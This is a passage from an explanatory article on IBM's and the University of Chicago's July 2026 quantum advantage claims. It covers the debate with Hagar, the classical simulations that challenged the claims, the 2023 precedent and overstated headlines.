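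In an earlier post, on 18 July, Aaronson argued that sampling experiments had clearly moved beyond easy classical simulation about two years before. He thought their main drawback was that checking the samples seemed as hard as faking them.

Aaronson was replying to the philosopher Amit Hagar, who takes the opposite view. In a preprint posted about three weeks before IBM's announcement, Hagar argued that all but one of the flagship demonstrations on today's noisy machines had failed within 18 months, either because someone reproduced them classically or because someone showed that they were, or would be, easy to simulate. Hagar's explanation is that the features that let noisy hardware run a circuit well (low effective depth, strong algebraic structure and connections only between neighbours) also let classical algorithms simplify it.

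Aaronson called the preprint "purely polemical". He objected that the running time of an algorithm Hagar seemed to rely on still grows exponentially with circuit depth, and that classical computers still can't feasibly simulate Google's and Quantinuum's largest random circuits.

IBM and Chicago's first two circuits fit Hagar's explanation well, because the chain layout and the Clifford structure helped both the hardware and the classical methods. But this doesn't prove that every hard circuit has structure that helps classical methods, and Quantinuum's random circuits have much less of it.

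Other experts avoided a yes-or-no verdict. PostQuantum reports that Jens Eisert, a physicist at the Free University of Berlin, described establishing quantum advantage as a gradual process of building confidence. Hangleiter told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that the Qedma and Algorithmiq papers essentially claim that their results seem hard to simulate, which he thought appropriate. Ivezic concluded that the advance in verification was real but the "era" was still "a claim awaiting community adjudication".

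### The precedent of 2023

IBM had been through a similar exchange in 2023, when its researchers published a paper in *Nature* about the kicked Ising model, a pulsed magnet much like the one Qedma's team later simulated. Using a 127-qubit chip and error mitigation, they estimated averages, some of which nobody could calculate by brute force. IBM described this as evidence of the "utility" of quantum computers but did not claim quantum advantage.

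According to the newsletter Quantum Pirates, other researchers reproduced the results on a laptop within weeks, using a form of Pauli propagation that took less time than the quantum experiment. In a 2024 paper, Joseph Tindall and colleagues used belief propagation on a tensor network arranged in the same pattern as the chip's qubits and got more accurate results than the quantum computer had.

In both 2023 and 2026, ruling out brute force was little evidence against classical methods that used the problem's structure. Using such methods, Tindall and colleagues produced a better answer than IBM's chip had in 2023, whereas Manabe and colleagues found that IBM's 2026 samples were about as accurate as the certificate implied.

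The newsletter Quantum Pirates argues that the 2023 simulations improved classical algorithms and did not make the experiment worthless. It considers IBM's July 2026 claims more defensible because they came with built-in verification.

IBM also presents such exchanges as a normal part of science. Discussing the July results with Live Science, IBM scientist Abhinav Kandala expected "the classical back-and-forth" to continue and said "that's how science progresses". IBM sometimes finds better classical methods itself. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *IBM’s quantum breakthrough arrives at CES 2026*, IBM researcher Peropadre said the company had found a much better classical method just days before it was due to present quantum results.

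Publishing the experiment was defensible because IBM released the circuit and the data, which let others test the claim within weeks. Refutations are also common in this field. *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (LaRose, 2024) reviews the experiments that have claimed an advantage and the later challenges to them. But this history was a reason to call the result a candidate for quantum advantage, as the tracker does, rather than a demonstration of it.

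### Headlines and corrections

Some headlines claimed more than IBM had. TechSpot reported a breakthrough "by proving the answer was correct", although the certificate does not check the published strings. Live Science wrote that any computation run through the circuit would be "trustworthy by design", which leaves out the assumptions about noise. Ars Technica stated in its headline that quantum computers outperform classical ones, but warned at the start of the article that a better classical algorithm might still overtake the quantum hardware.

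On 26 August, 12 days after Manabe and colleagues posted their simulation, IBM's press release still described the first circuit's task as classically intractable, with no correction or mention of the simulation. The University of Chicago had also left its version unchanged, including a subheading that used the same phrase. The researchers did explain the change of circuit in their revised paper.

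None of the three July papers had been peer reviewed when IBM announced them. The sampling paper was in its third preprint version by December.
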